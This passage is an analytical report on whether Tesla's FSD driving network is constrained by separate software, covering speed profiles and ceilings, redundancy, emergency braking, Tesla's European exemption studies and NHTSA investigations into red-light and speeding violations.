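The opendbc files define a message for speed control named DAS_control. Its fields are a set speed, the state of the cruise control, an emergency-braking event, the minimum and maximum acceleration, the minimum and maximum jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), a counter, and a checksum.

The jerk fields matter because whatever sets the jerk limit has real influence over an urgent stop. In Elluswamy's example of the spinning car, the network requested braking of about 4 metres per second squared. The car would reach that deceleration in half a second with a jerk limit of 8 metres per second cubed, but would take two seconds with a limit of 2. At motorway speed, it would travel about another 45 metres in the extra time.

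Elluswamy describes the network's output as steering and acceleration and doesn't mention jerk. It's therefore plausible that ordinary code fills in the jerk limits, perhaps with fixed numbers, but the network could produce them too. The message format has a place for these limits, but neither the format nor a recording of the bus shows which program produced the values. The same is true of the set speed and the acceleration range.

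According to Tessie's *APP_w050_aeb_event*, which describes the alert for emergency braking, the driving computer engages the brakes and warns the driver when it detects a potential frontal collision. Emergency braking therefore runs on the same computer as the driving network, and a failure of the whole computer could disable both. The alert doesn't show whether emergency braking can act on a command from the network while FSD is driving.

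At least one more controller appears to sit between the driving computer and the brakes. The drive inverter, which controls the motor, requests braking torque from the brake unit. According to Tessie's *IDB_a069_DIchassisControlDLC*, the brake unit may not produce that torque if the request is missing or has the wrong length for more than 200 milliseconds. The inverter can also detect conditions that make emergency braking unavailable, according to Tessie's *DI_a130_aebFault*. Tesla could limit the network's braking or acceleration in the inverter, but the alerts don't describe such a limit.

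### Are both processors now needed to drive?

When Tesla introduced HW3 in 2019, it presented the computer's two processors as a safety feature. Each had its own memory, storage and copy of the operating system, so that one could take over if the other crashed. Electrek's *Tesla’s new Autopilot computer is only at 5% capacity* reported that Musk put the new computer's workload at about 5% of its capacity, which seemed to leave plenty of room for a spare copy of the software.

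Node B, the second processor, at first ran only a "do nothing" loop. Green found that in release 2019.40.50.1 it started a full copy of the Autopilot software instead. Teslarati's *Tesla starts activating HW3's Autopilot Dual Redundancy in latest update* noted that before this release, the driver had to take over if the software crashed. Green's finding does not show that the second copy could take control of a moving car.

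After Tesla's software grew, a Tesla Motors Club forum member posting as Knightshade argued that Tesla was using both processors for the main driving task and no longer had a backup. Knightshade said that Musk and his colleagues had promoted full redundancy several times, and that the chip's layout made little sense for any other purpose. Another member objected that a Level 4 car needs only enough backup to reach a minimal risk condition, so the second processor could run a smaller, different program. That member was right about the standard but didn't show that Tesla had written such a program.

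Green's later figures support Knightshade on one point. In version 13, node B had 7.5 GB of networks and node A had 2.3 GB, so node A could not have held a full copy of node B's networks. HW4's extra capacity was not enough to avoid this problem easily. Tesla Oracle's *All that we know about Tesla FSD Hardware 4 (HW4) computer* reports that Green found three neural-network accelerators and 20 processor cores on each of its two chips, compared with two and 12 in HW3. HW3 is more limited, with 8 GB of memory in total, according to Electrek's *Tesla patents ‘clever math trick’ for HW3*.

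Tesla still advertises HW4 as redundant. According to TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus*, the company says both sides run the same tasks, continuously check each other's results and can take over from each other. That can't be literally true of version 13 if green's figures are right. It may have become true in version 14, or it may apply only to some tasks. Elluswamy's June 2026 remarks, about chips that hold copies of the networks but also work together, give some support to both redundancy and a division of work. A small network on node A that could stop the car would fit most of this evidence, but nobody has shown that one exists.

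The alerts don't establish whether the Autopilot features need both processors or whether the backup is a true spare. Tessie's *APS w135 appCritical* describes a further processor that watches the main Autopilot processor and makes the features unavailable if the main one stops working properly. Tessie's *APS w159 apbCritical* describes the same response to a failure of the backup processor. That response would be expected if the features need both processors, but a cautious manufacturer would also disable them rather than let the car drive itself without a spare.

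This watchdog is a limited supervisory layer that can withdraw the whole driving function. Like the cross-checking between the chips and the backup in the steering, it protects mainly against broken hardware. According to Tessie's *EPAS3S a155 backupEacActive*, a second steering controller takes over control of the angle if the main one has a fault. The second controller would also carry out a bad request from the network, just as the main one would.

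## What decides how fast the car may go?

Tesla's documents describe a maximum speed that is separate from the speed FSD chooses. In the United States, owners of newer cars can no longer adjust this maximum directly while driving and instead choose among five speed profiles. Owners in Europe can still adjust it, as the rules there require. The software appears to store the maximum as an explicit number, but it is less clear whether anything forces the network to stay below it.

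### From a set maximum to speed profiles

Before version 14, drivers limited FSD's speed mainly by setting a percentage. The April 2025 edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, lists this setting as Max Speed Offset, the percentage by which FSD may exceed the detected speed limit if necessary. With a 50 mph limit, a 10% offset gave a maximum of 55 mph. Drivers could adjust the offset with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. A late 2024 edition also describes an automatic offset, which let the car drive at the speed the software determined to be most natural.

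Tesla's driving profiles are older than version 14, but they originally had little to do with speed limits. Cristovao reports in *Tesla introducing Autopilot driving styles with 'FSD Profiles'* that Tesla added three, Chill, Average and Assertive, to a test release in 2021. Singh writes in *Tesla to Add New ‘Hurry’ Mode to FSD Driving Profiles* that they controlled how closely the car followed traffic and how aggressively it manoeuvred. Tesla later renamed Average to Standard and Assertive to Hurry.

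Version 14 tied the maximum speed to the profiles, so that "the more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed," as Tesla wrote in release notes that Tessie reproduces. The scroll wheel now selected a profile instead of a precise offset. The Sloth profile arrived with the first release of version 14 on October 7, 2025, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025). The Mad Max profile followed about nine days later in release 14.1.2, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*.

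| Profile | Introduced | What Tesla says the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | October 2025 | Drives at or below the speed limit, and chooses lanes more conservatively than in Chill |
| Chill | 2021 | Keeps to slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible |
| Standard | 2021, as Average | Drives at "normal speed" and adjusts to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | 2021, as Assertive | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
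| Mad Max | October 2025 | Drives faster than in Hurry and changes lanes more often still |

Tesla defines only the Sloth profile in relation to the speed limit. It has not published a figure for how far the car may exceed the limit in the other profiles. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Sloth had become the default and the manual defined all five profiles for the first time. In January the definition of Sloth was "under the speed limit", and by August Tesla had changed it to "at or below".

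Some owners miss the old speed control. One wrote in a Cybertruck owners' forum that he had used version 13 almost all the time in his 25 mph neighbourhood because he could set the speed himself. He said version 14 treated the same streets as 30 or 45 mph roads, so he had to keep switching it off. Elluswamy responded to such complaints on August 3, 2026, in a post that Teslarati quotes. He called maximum speed control "an anti pattern", a programmers' term for a common solution that causes more trouble than it saves, and said Tesla was working on learning drivers' "implied preferences" instead.

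This was a choice about the controls, not a technical consequence of using an end-to-end network. Tesla still listed the percentage offset for older cars in August 2026. The European version of FSD also lets the driver set the maximum speed with the scroll wheel.

FSD may also have an absolute cap. In the US manual, Tesla states that a driver can switch FSD on at any speed below 85 mph (140 km/h), but this limit may not apply once FSD is on. On the Cybertruck forum, an owner reported getting a ticket after a police officer followed his car in Mad Max mode at up to 88 mph in a 65 mph zone. Another member replied that FSD would not go that fast, and the owner then recalled seeing 84 mph on the display. A cap near 85 mph would fit this exchange, but so would many other explanations.

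### Does a profile instruct the network or limit it?

A profile could be an input to the network. Tesla would train the network on labeled examples of calm and hurried driving, and the car would give it the label for the chosen profile along with the camera images. The network would then determine what "Hurry" means on a given road. Alternatively, the profile could limit the network's output. A program outside the network would look up the maximum speed for that profile and reduce any output above it.

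The documented effects on lanes favour the reading that the profile is an input to the network. A program that only reduces the speed cannot keep a car out of the fast lane, as Chill is meant to do. Whatever chooses the lanes must receive the profile, and Tesla says the network now chooses them. A higher speed ceiling might by itself lead to more overtaking, which would explain the frequent lane changes in Mad Max, but only if the network received the ceiling as an input. Besides the profile, Tesla lists navigation data, past data from other Teslas, the speed of nearby vehicles and posted limits as influences.

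The link to the maximum speed favours the output reading, and so do some road observations. In November 2025, a tester for Teslarati found that Hurry in release 14.2.1 seemed capped at 10 mph over the speed limit on highways, and that the profiles behaved like fixed offsets. Switching from Mad Max to Hurry made the car brake abruptly. A program that enforces a ceiling would do this if the ceiling suddenly dropped and nothing smoothed the change, but a network that received a new maximum as an input might do the same.

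A separate setting provides better evidence. A forum member, browncowboy, reported that an owner can set a speed cap of 50 mph or higher while the car is in Park, and that the cap applies both under FSD and in manual driving. The driving network does not control the car's speed in manual driving, so other software must enforce the cap then. If the same software enforces it under FSD, the car has at least one speed limit that the network cannot exceed. But Tesla could instead pass the cap to the network as an input under FSD. The report also rests on one owner's experience.

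A profile probably both guides how the network drives and sets a maximum speed. Tesla writes in the Dutch owner's manual that the maximum speed limits how fast the car drives "but does not determine how quickly" FSD drives it, so FSD sets the car's speed within that maximum. This is the clearest public description of the arrangement, although "limits" could still refer to a maximum that the network has only learned to stay under.

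### The ceiling in Tesla's European request

Tesla's request to European regulators contains more detail about this maximum. Of the five exemptions it asked for, the fifth would let FSD "adjust the maximum speed" to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the detected limit. In the study supporting the request, Tesla distinguishes three quantities or functions:

- **System-determined speed limit:** the limit that the car believes applies to the road.
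- **Current maximum speed:** the highest speed to which the system will take the car.
- **Vision max speed:** a function that can raise the current maximum above the system-determined limit.

Suppose the car detects a limit of 80 km/h while the traffic around it is moving at 95. Without the exemption or a higher setting from the driver, the current maximum is 80. Vision max speed might raise it to 95, and FSD could then drive at any speed up to 95.

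Two of these terms come from the law, so they may not be the names of variables in Tesla's software. The original text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, defines the "current maximum speed" and requires the system to determine a road speed limit. Tesla would have had to use these terms however its software worked. "Vision max speed" is not a term in the regulation, and is probably Tesla's own name for a working part of the system.

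The way Tesla chose its samples is stronger evidence that the ceiling exists as an explicit value. Tesla selected moments when vision max speed had raised the current maximum above the system-determined limit, which required records of both speeds, or at least a record that one exceeded the other. A network that only produced steering and acceleration, with the information about suitable speed spread across billions of weights, would leave no such record.

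The word "vision" suggests that this explicit number comes from a neural network, at least in part. In the Dutch manual, Tesla describes a customer setting named Contextual Max Speed, which adjusts the maximum speed according to visual cues. This is probably the same function under another name. If so, one network may estimate the maximum speed for another, with little hand-written code involved.

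The existence of the number doesn't prove that it is a hard limit. Ordinary code might reduce every request above it, or the car might feed it to the driving network, which has learned to stay below it most of the time. The regulation puts pressure on Tesla to make it a hard limit in Europe, because it requires the system to keep the car at or below the current maximum automatically. The requirement uses the word "shall", which UNECE explains in its introduction is for requirements that manufacturers must always meet. A simple limiter is the easiest way to do that. But the regulation lets the manufacturer choose the method, and Tesla applied under an amended version whose wording may differ.

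#### What Study 8 measured

To support the request, Tesla analysed 708 randomly selected samples of driving by its European engineering fleet on controlled-access roads and city streets. In every sample, vision max speed had raised the maximum, the car was exceeding the system-determined limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction ahead or behind. Tesla then removed samples in which the car's speed or the median speed of the surrounding traffic was below 25 km/h, which left 680.

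In 12 of the 680 samples, or 1.8%, the Tesla was going faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. It was never going faster than the fastest vehicle. In Tesla's summary table, though, the car stayed at or below the fastest vehicle's speed in 99.9% of cases. Tesla doesn't explain the difference, but one exception among all 708 samples would round to that figure, and it may have been among the 28 low-speed samples that Tesla removed.

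The result provides little evidence about the cases that worry regulators most. Tesla required another vehicle to be present, which excluded empty roads, where the car has no traffic to match and a person stepping into the road may not expect a speeding car. A car close behind another vehicle also can't go faster than it for long without hitting or overtaking it, so staying below the fastest speed partly results from ordinary following. Even in a random sample, zero cases in 680 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

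The study also leaves out how far above the limit the cars were driving. A car doing 52 km/h in a 50 zone would count the same as one doing 70, provided the traffic was equally fast.

Tesla's justification also changes. In the request, the purpose is to drive at an appropriate speed for the traffic, but in the study's conclusions, vision max speed "corrects for incorrect speed limit determination". Raising the maximum to 80 restores the legal limit if the car has misread an 80 sign as 30, but if the car has read the sign correctly, raising the maximum lets it break the speed limit to match the surrounding traffic. Study 8 doesn't report how often the detected limit was wrong, so it can't show which of these uses Tesla was asking regulators to approve.

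#### From 50% to 10%

In Europe, Tesla offers Contextual Max Speed and a Speed Offset instead of the American profiles, Claims Journal (2026) reported in June. The Speed Offset sets the maximum at a fixed percentage above the detected limit. Under the original UN regulation, the system "shall not enable the driver to set a default offset" above the limit. None of the five exemptions in Tesla's dashboard clearly covers such an offset.

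Both functions became an obstacle to approval across the EU. Sweden warned against approval unless Tesla stopped its cars from exceeding posted limits, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*, although the agency that represents Sweden on the EU committee told reporters it was still working out its position. An Estonian official disagreed, arguing that the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. In September the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, asked regulators to reject both functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026).

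On November 3, the RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla, including a cut from 50% to 10% in how far the car may exceed the speed limit (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a road with an 80 km/h limit, the highest permitted speed would fall from 120 to 88 km/h. EU member states may vote on December 15 on the system, renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

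The change from 50% to 10% suggests that the margin is a setting outside the network's weights, because it is a uniform percentage that an engineer could lower by editing one number. A learned margin, like learned behaviour at stop signs, would need retraining. The change doesn't show whether the car would refuse a request for 89 km/h on that 80 km/h road.

### Cornering faster than the regulation allows

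Tesla's fourth exemption concerns sideways acceleration, which depends on speed as well as steering. The UN regulation in effect limits it to 3 metres per second squared for cars. On a curve with a radius of 50 metres, a car would reach that limit at about 44 km/h.

A car may already exceed this limit if the system shows the driver what is coming, no inattention warning is active, the car remains controllable and it is travelling at or below the detected speed limit. During a lane change, the system must be designed to avoid a total above 3.5. If vision max speed had taken a car above the detected speed limit, the car would no longer meet the speed condition, which may be one reason Tesla asked for both exemptions.

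In support, Tesla reported that cars under FSD reached 3 metres per second squared 55% to 75% less often than cars with human drivers:

| Where | FSD, events per 1,000 miles | Manual driving, events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| North America, highways | 11.3 | 26.0 |
| North America, other roads | 364.6 | 816.1 |
| Europe, highways | 7.4 | 29.5 |
| Europe, other roads | 304.1 | 1,086.9 |

The European comparison is weaker because the FSD figures come from engineering drivers and the manual ones from customers. Tesla concludes that FSD "already rarely exceeds the regulatory threshold", but away from highways its own figures amount to one event about every 2.7 miles in North America and every 3.3 miles in Europe. They show that no software limited those cars to 3 metres per second squared. A higher cap may exist, like the steering-angle limit described in the Autosteer alerts, but Tesla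 gives no figure for one.

### Mad Max and the school-zone petition

Within days of Mad Max's release, the US regulator NHTSA confirmed that it was asking Tesla for information about the profile, after some drivers reported on social media that cars using it exceeded speed limits (Claims Journal, *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode*, 2025). Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into traffic violations under FSD, covering 2.9 million vehicles (Carrier Management, 2025).

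In the same statement, NHTSA said that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. So in a supervised car, the driver is the layer that is supposed to enforce the speed limit, even when a profile supplied by Tesla takes the car above it. A Cybercab with no driver lacks this layer.

On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency opened a review, DP26010, on October 9 and estimated that it covers 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA counted no crashes or injuries. The October record lists the petition as open, pending a decision to grant or deny it, and contains no finding that the robotaxis were speeding.

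If the allegation is true, the robotaxis have no limit that always keeps them at or below the legal speed, though they could still have a hard limit at some other speed. A school-zone limit often applies only at certain hours or while lights are flashing. If the software missed this and took the limit to be 35 mph when it was 20, a working limiter could hold the car to 35 and the car would still break the law. The owner whose car treated his 25 mph streets as 45 mph roads described the same kind of error.

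The car might also have recognised the lower limit and exceeded it anyway. Tesla may have allowed a margin above the limit, as it does for owners, or the network may have exceeded a maximum speed that nothing enforced. Only the last explanation would show that the network can exceed its maximum speed, and a video of a car passing a school sign looks the same in every case.

In Tesla's tests in six European cities, FSD passed 649 of 652 school-zone tests. This offers limited reassurance, because Tesla counted a test as passed if the safety driver did not need to intervene, and did not publish the cars' speeds. FSD did worse with digital speed signs, whose limits change. It passed 98% of those tests overall, but only 215 of 248 in one group of daytime runs.

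For Study 8, Tesla identified moments when the current maximum exceeded the detected limit and compared them with the car's speed. If the robotaxis record the same values, NHTSA could request those from the moments shown in the three videos and check whether the detected limit was wrong, the maximum was too high, or the car exceeded its own maximum.

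## Does anything overrule the network before a collision or at a red light?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) stays on while FSD is driving. Tesla counted more than 67,000 AEB activations under FSD in North America in the first ten months of 2025, which makes AEB the best-documented software that can act against the driving network. There is no public evidence of an equivalent for red lights or stop signs. US regulators have identified six crashes in which a Tesla under FSD entered an intersection on a red light.

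### Which safety functions stay on?

In its submission to European regulators, Tesla lists "active safety features" that work when a human is driving. Some only warn the driver. Those that brake, steer or hold back the motor could also limit the network if Tesla leaves them on under FSD.

| Feature | What it does | Does it operate under FSD? |
|---|---|---|
| AEB | Brakes when it detects a car or obstacle that the vehicle may hit | Yes: Tesla counts its activations |
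| Forward collision warning | Warns of slower or stationary vehicles ahead | Yes: Tesla counts warnings during FSD lane changes |
| Obstacle-aware acceleration | Reduces acceleration at low speed when there is an obstacle in front | Not established |
| Lane departure avoidance | Steers to keep the car in its lane | Not established |
| Emergency lane departure avoidance | Steers the car back if it is leaving its lane and could hit something | Not established |
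| Side collision warning, blind spot monitoring | Warn of vehicles or obstacles alongside | Not established |

The evidence that forward collision warnings operate while FSD is driving is indirect. Tesla reports that, away from highways, these warnings were 89% less frequent during FSD's lane changes than during manual ones, so at least some occurred while FSD was driving.

Obstacle-aware acceleration would be a useful limit on the network if it stayed on under FSD. It only needs to detect something in front of a slow car and reduce the power, regardless of how much the human or software driver has requested. The lane functions would be harder to combine with FSD. Lane departure avoidance is meant to stop a car from crossing lane markings, but the network may cross one to get around a parked van, so Tesla would have to switch the function off or make it ignore deliberate crossings. Tesla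 also lists a feature that guards against pressing the wrong pedal, which would matter under FSD only if the driver touched the accelerator.

### Emergency braking under FSD

Study 2 of the submission compares AEB activations per million miles under FSD and in manual driving. The North American figures come from customers' cars between January and October 2025. In Europe, Tesla's engineering drivers used FSD, and customers did the manual driving.

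| Type of road | North America, FSD | North America, manual | Europe, FSD | Europe, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 30.9 | 118.6 | 7.6 | 112.6 |
| Arterial roads (main through roads) | 34.4 | 176.0 | 6.7 | 303.8 |
| Urban collectors (busier town streets) | 44.1 | 231.2 | 119.3 | 454.4 |
| Local access roads | 55.9 | 343.8 | 682.7 | 653.6 |

Tesla calculates that the North American activation rates are 74% to 84% lower under FSD than in manual driving. There were still 67,434 activations in 1.9 billion miles under FSD, or about one every 28,000 miles.

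These activations are evidence that AEB is separate from the driving decision. AEB also works when a human, rather than the network, is driving. Tesla's logs also distinguish AEB from ordinary hard braking. During the summer of 2025, cars under FSD on North American highways braked at 3 metres per second squared or more about 770 times per million miles, roughly 25 times as often as AEB activated there.

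Study 2 doesn't show what the network was doing when AEB activated. The network may have been accelerating towards a stopped car, in which case AEB overruled it. Or it may already have been braking, in which case AEB added force or changed nothing. Some activations were probably false alarms. So the figures show that AEB operates under FSD, but not how many collisions it prevented.

#### Why fewer activations are hard to interpret

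Tesla treats a low AEB rate as a sign of safer driving, reasoning that AEB acts only when a crash is imminent. Safer driving plausibly explains much of the difference, since a network that keeps its distance will need emergency braking less often. But an attentive driver who sees FSD getting too close to something may brake first, so AEB never activates. The North American rates therefore reflect both the network and the driver supervising it.

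The European data should separate the two better, because Tesla trains its engineering drivers there to use FSD with as little human input as possible. On local access roads, their cars had 37 activations in about 54,000 miles, slightly above the manual rate and 12 times the North American rate under FSD. Tesla points out that the sample is small and spans several software versions, including the change from version 13 to version 14.

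Those 37 events were also clustered. If they were independent, their variance would be about equal to the mean, but in Tesla's figures it is six times the mean. A few difficult streets, or repeated false alarms at the same object, could account for much of the total. On European highways, where the engineers were equally reluctant to intervene, the rate was lower than in North America. The European data are too sparse to show how often FSD would need AEB with nobody ready to brake. Tesla also slightly overstates the European results, giving the reduction on the other three types of road as 77% to 97% when its own regression puts urban collectors at 70%.

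A low rate could also occur because AEB misses the same pedestrians as the network. AEB doesn't activate in those cases, so Study 2 records nothing.

#### What AEB shares with the network

In a US defect investigation opened in 2016, Tesla told regulators that its automatic emergency braking (AEB) used both radar and cameras. With radar gone, AEB has to use the cameras to detect what is down the road, and it runs on the same computer as the network.

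Glare, fog or dirt on a lens can therefore affect the driving network and emergency braking at the same time. NHTSA is examining nine crashes that happened in reduced visibility while FSD was in use. An emergency brake with a different kind of sensor would be most valuable in those conditions.

It is not publicly known whether AEB has its own neural network for recognising obstacles, and this greatly affects how much protection AEB adds. Suppose the driving network misses one stationary obstacle in 10,000, and AEB misses one in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss about one obstacle in a million. If AEB gets its list of obstacles from the driving network, it will miss nearly everything that the network does, and the combined rate will stay close to one in 10,000. AEB would then be useful mainly when the network had detected an obstacle but chosen a bad path or speed. With separate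 networks trained on the same video, the combined rate would be somewhere between these two figures.

AEB is also a last resort, even when it detects the danger. Tesla cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which cars with AEB still had about half as many police-reported rear-end crashes as cars without it. In the ten months of Study 2, Tesla recorded 382 major collisions under FSD in North America. AEB may have reduced the impact in some of them, but it could not have stopped another car from hitting the Tesla from behind.

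AEB is a particularly poor substitute for stopping at a red light because it reacts to a predicted collision, and a car that runs a red light through an empty junction isn't about to hit anything. In the 2016 investigation, Tesla described its AEB as designed for vehicles "moving in the same general direction", which excludes crossing traffic. The current description mentions any car or obstacle, so the function may now cover more. Crossing traffic is still difficult because the other car can be far away when the Tesla sets off. A Tesla that pulls away at 2 metres per second squared takes about three seconds to travel ten metres into a junction, and a car that reaches the same point from the side at 50 km/h is more than 40 metres away at the start of those three seconds.

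The driving software, automatic emergency braking (AEB) and the human driver together failed to prevent a fatal crash in New Jersey on July 6, 2025. A 2019 Model 3 drove past a stop sign in Buena Vista Township and struck a Honda Civic that was turning left, killing the Honda's 82-year-old driver. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a report in which Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted other fields, and the public record doesn't establish whether the car was using FSD or the older Autopilot, or whether AEB braked.

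### The investigation into red lights

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. Its opening record lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

Red lights are one of the two main problems. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report of cars that failed to stop fully, stay stopped, or detect and display the signal's correct state. It also had reports of six crashes, four of which caused injuries, in which a Tesla under FSD approached a red light, continued into the junction and hit other vehicles. The other main problem is driving on the wrong side of the road, for example after a turn or across a double yellow line. A smaller group of reports concerns cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane marked for going straight.

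In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven on while the light was still red. A car that never slows down may not have detected the light, but one that stops and then leaves either misread the signal after stopping, followed a green light meant for another lane, or treated the red light like a stop sign. A program that held the car still for as long as it detected red would have prevented the last mistake, but not necessarily the other two.

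As with speeding in Mad Max mode, NHTSA holds the driver responsible for obeying the law, so its investigation focuses on whether FSD gives the driver enough time to do so. Some complaints alleged that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do, and some lane changes into oncoming traffic appeared to leave little chance to intervene. A driver whose car has correctly stopped at a red light may also be less prepared for it to move off.

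Because NHTSA opened the case on the day version 14 first reached customers, the original reports almost certainly concern earlier versions. Carrier Management reported that Tesla updated FSD that same week. Similar problems are still being reported. In August 2026, a driver said that version 14.3.7 failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026). This is one driver's account, but railway crossings are within the scope of PE25012.

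#### What NHTSA asked Tesla to explain

By December 3, 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. Electrek (2026) described these as 80 documented violations and put the increase at 60%, but the increase from 58 to 80 is 38%. NHTSA says more cautiously that the reports "may relate to the alleged defect".

In the letter it sent Tesla that day, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked questions whose answers would settle whether anything checks the network at a traffic light. It required Tesla to describe the system's "theory of operation" (how it is designed to work) for signals, signs and lane markings, and to explain the roles of map data and camera perception and what the system does when they conflict. For each crash, NHTSA wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the signal state that the system perceived, what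 it showed the driver, what it planned to do and whether its perception conflicted with the map.

The letter also names Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, a feature NHTSA counts as related to FSD. The letter is a request for information, so naming the feature doesn't show that its software plays any part in FSD today. If separate software for stopping at lights still runs beside the end-to-end network, it would be an obvious candidate for a supervisory layer.

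Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) granted the first of four extensions, which moved the deadline for most of them to February 23. Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day. The records came from a keyword search and many were unrelated to traffic violations, so their number doesn't measure how often FSD breaks the law.

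In the later extensions, NHTSA gave Tesla until March 9 to supply video and vehicle data. It then moved the deadline for Tesla's tests and list of software changes to April 13, and limited those answers to FSD (Supervised). NHTSA set staged deadlines for the crash timelines, with the last supporting narratives due on April 17. None of these extensions postponed the theory of operation, so Tesla presumably submitted it in February.

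No public copy of that answer seems to exist, and Tesla is unlikely to volunteer one. In the investigation of crashes in poor visibility, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep its "detailed explanations" of FSD secret "in perpetuity". Tesla argued that competitors could use them to improve their own cars, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. These are ordinary commercial reasons, and the request isn't evidence that the documents would embarrass Tesla. NHTSA may therefore already know whether a red-light check exists, but the public has to infer it.

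PE25012 is a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. Electrek described it as still running separately in March 2026, when NHTSA moved the visibility case to the next stage. No upgrade, recall or closure seems to have followed by early December 2026.

### What Tesla may have changed in Joppa

Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the state police, and concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". The agency understands that Tesla "has since taken action to address the issue at this intersection", but the record doesn't describe the action.

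Repeated failures at one place suggest a cause in the place itself, such as a signal at an odd angle, a green light for a neighbouring lane that is easier to see, or a mistake in the map. Tesla could have responded in several ways:

- **Correcting the map.** If the car's map linked the wrong signal to a lane, or put the stop line in the wrong place, Tesla could fix the entry without retraining anything. The network would receive better information and still make the decision.
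- **Retraining the network.** Tesla could collect video from the intersection, add examples of cars waiting there and release a new version. This would probably also change how cars behave at similar junctions.
- **Adding a local rule.** Ordinary code could make every car wait for the driver's confirmation at that location, or prevent FSD from operating there. Of the four, only this would be a supervisory layer.
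- **Changing the route.** The navigation could direct cars around the intersection, leaving the fault in place.

The words "at this intersection" make a local change more likely than a general one, and the simplest local change would be a map correction. In its December letter, NHTSA asked for the identifier and version of the map data at the location of each incident, which suggests it considered the map a possible cause. It also asked Tesla to describe every modification related to the violations, so the explanation for Joppa is probably in the confidential file.

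Any local fix is limited because Tesla must first know that a location is a problem. Tesla learned about Joppa because several cars failed there and the police noticed, but at an equally confusing junction with less traffic, the first failure may be a crash.

### Interventions on Tesla's European test routes

Study 7 of Tesla's submission is more systematic. Between June and November 2025, trained safety drivers repeatedly drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Tesla chose the routes for their difficulty and says it had not trained FSD on them. Each encounter with a road feature, such as a traffic light or a roundabout, counted as one test. The car failed if the driver judged that they had to step in to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation.

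The car failed 846 of 34,024 traffic-light tests, or 2.5%, and 191 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 7.1%. Lights and stop signs made up 16% of the tests in the study but 46% of the failures.

Even with a pass rate of 97.5% at traffic lights, drivers had to intervene at a light about 1.4 times per run, or once every 27 kilometres. They made 611 runs over the six routes and intervened 846 times at traffic lights. Each run took roughly an hour and included about 56 traffic-light tests. If failures were equally likely at every light, only about a quarter of the runs would have had no interventions at traffic lights. At stop signs, drivers intervened about once every three runs.

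The 34,024 tests cover perhaps 300 different lights, which the cars passed repeatedly, and failures were probably not equally likely at each one. A few badly placed lights, like those in Joppa, could account for many of the interventions. Failure rates also varied between groups of daytime runs, from 0.6% to 4.1% at traffic lights and from 1.4% to 11.9% at stop signs. Tesla's narrow confidence intervals assume the tests are independent, so they understate how much the rate could differ in another city.

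An intervention at a traffic light also doesn't always mean the car was about to run a red light. It may have stopped at a green light with traffic behind it, or blocked the junction. Tesla doesn't break down the 846 failures by cause.

Tesla counted no safety-critical events in any of these tests. That is compatible with 846 interventions, because the safety driver's job was to act before an event became critical. The count applies to FSD with a trained professional ready to take over, and is little evidence of what would have happened if the professional had waited.

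### Is there a red-light veto?

A red-light veto would be a program outside the network that stops the car from entering a junction on red, whatever the network outputs. The crashes in PE25012 rule out a veto that works every time. The European tests are weaker evidence, because the safety driver intervened and a veto might have acted a moment later. Either Tesla has no veto, or it has one that makes the same perception errors as the network, or it has one with rules loose enough to allow these cases.

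The simplest explanation is that nothing overrules the network at a red light. This also agrees best with Tesla's own account, in which the network itself is responsible for obeying signals. The company lists emergency braking among its safety features, but nothing comparable for signals. The stop-sign results also support this explanation. Safety drivers intervened in one in 14 stop-sign tests, but they should rarely have had to if a simple program enforced a full stop at every sign on the map. The failures are less surprising if the car relies only on the network's trained tendency to stop. However, some of the interventions may have concerned what the car did after stopping, and some signs may have been missing from the map.

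A veto could also exist but rely on the same reading of the light as the network. If the cameras or the software that interprets their images mistook red for green, the network would go and the veto wouldn't stop it. Complaints that the car displayed the wrong signal state fit this explanation, as does a failure that repeats at one intersection. But they fit equally well with there being no veto, since the car would run a misread light with or without one of this kind.

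The useful cases would be those where the car correctly displayed a red light and drove through it, because a veto that used that reading would have stopped the car. NHTSA's public summary combines failures to stay stopped and failures to display the right signal in one total, so it doesn't show how many incidents were of this kind. The timelines the agency requested would separate them.

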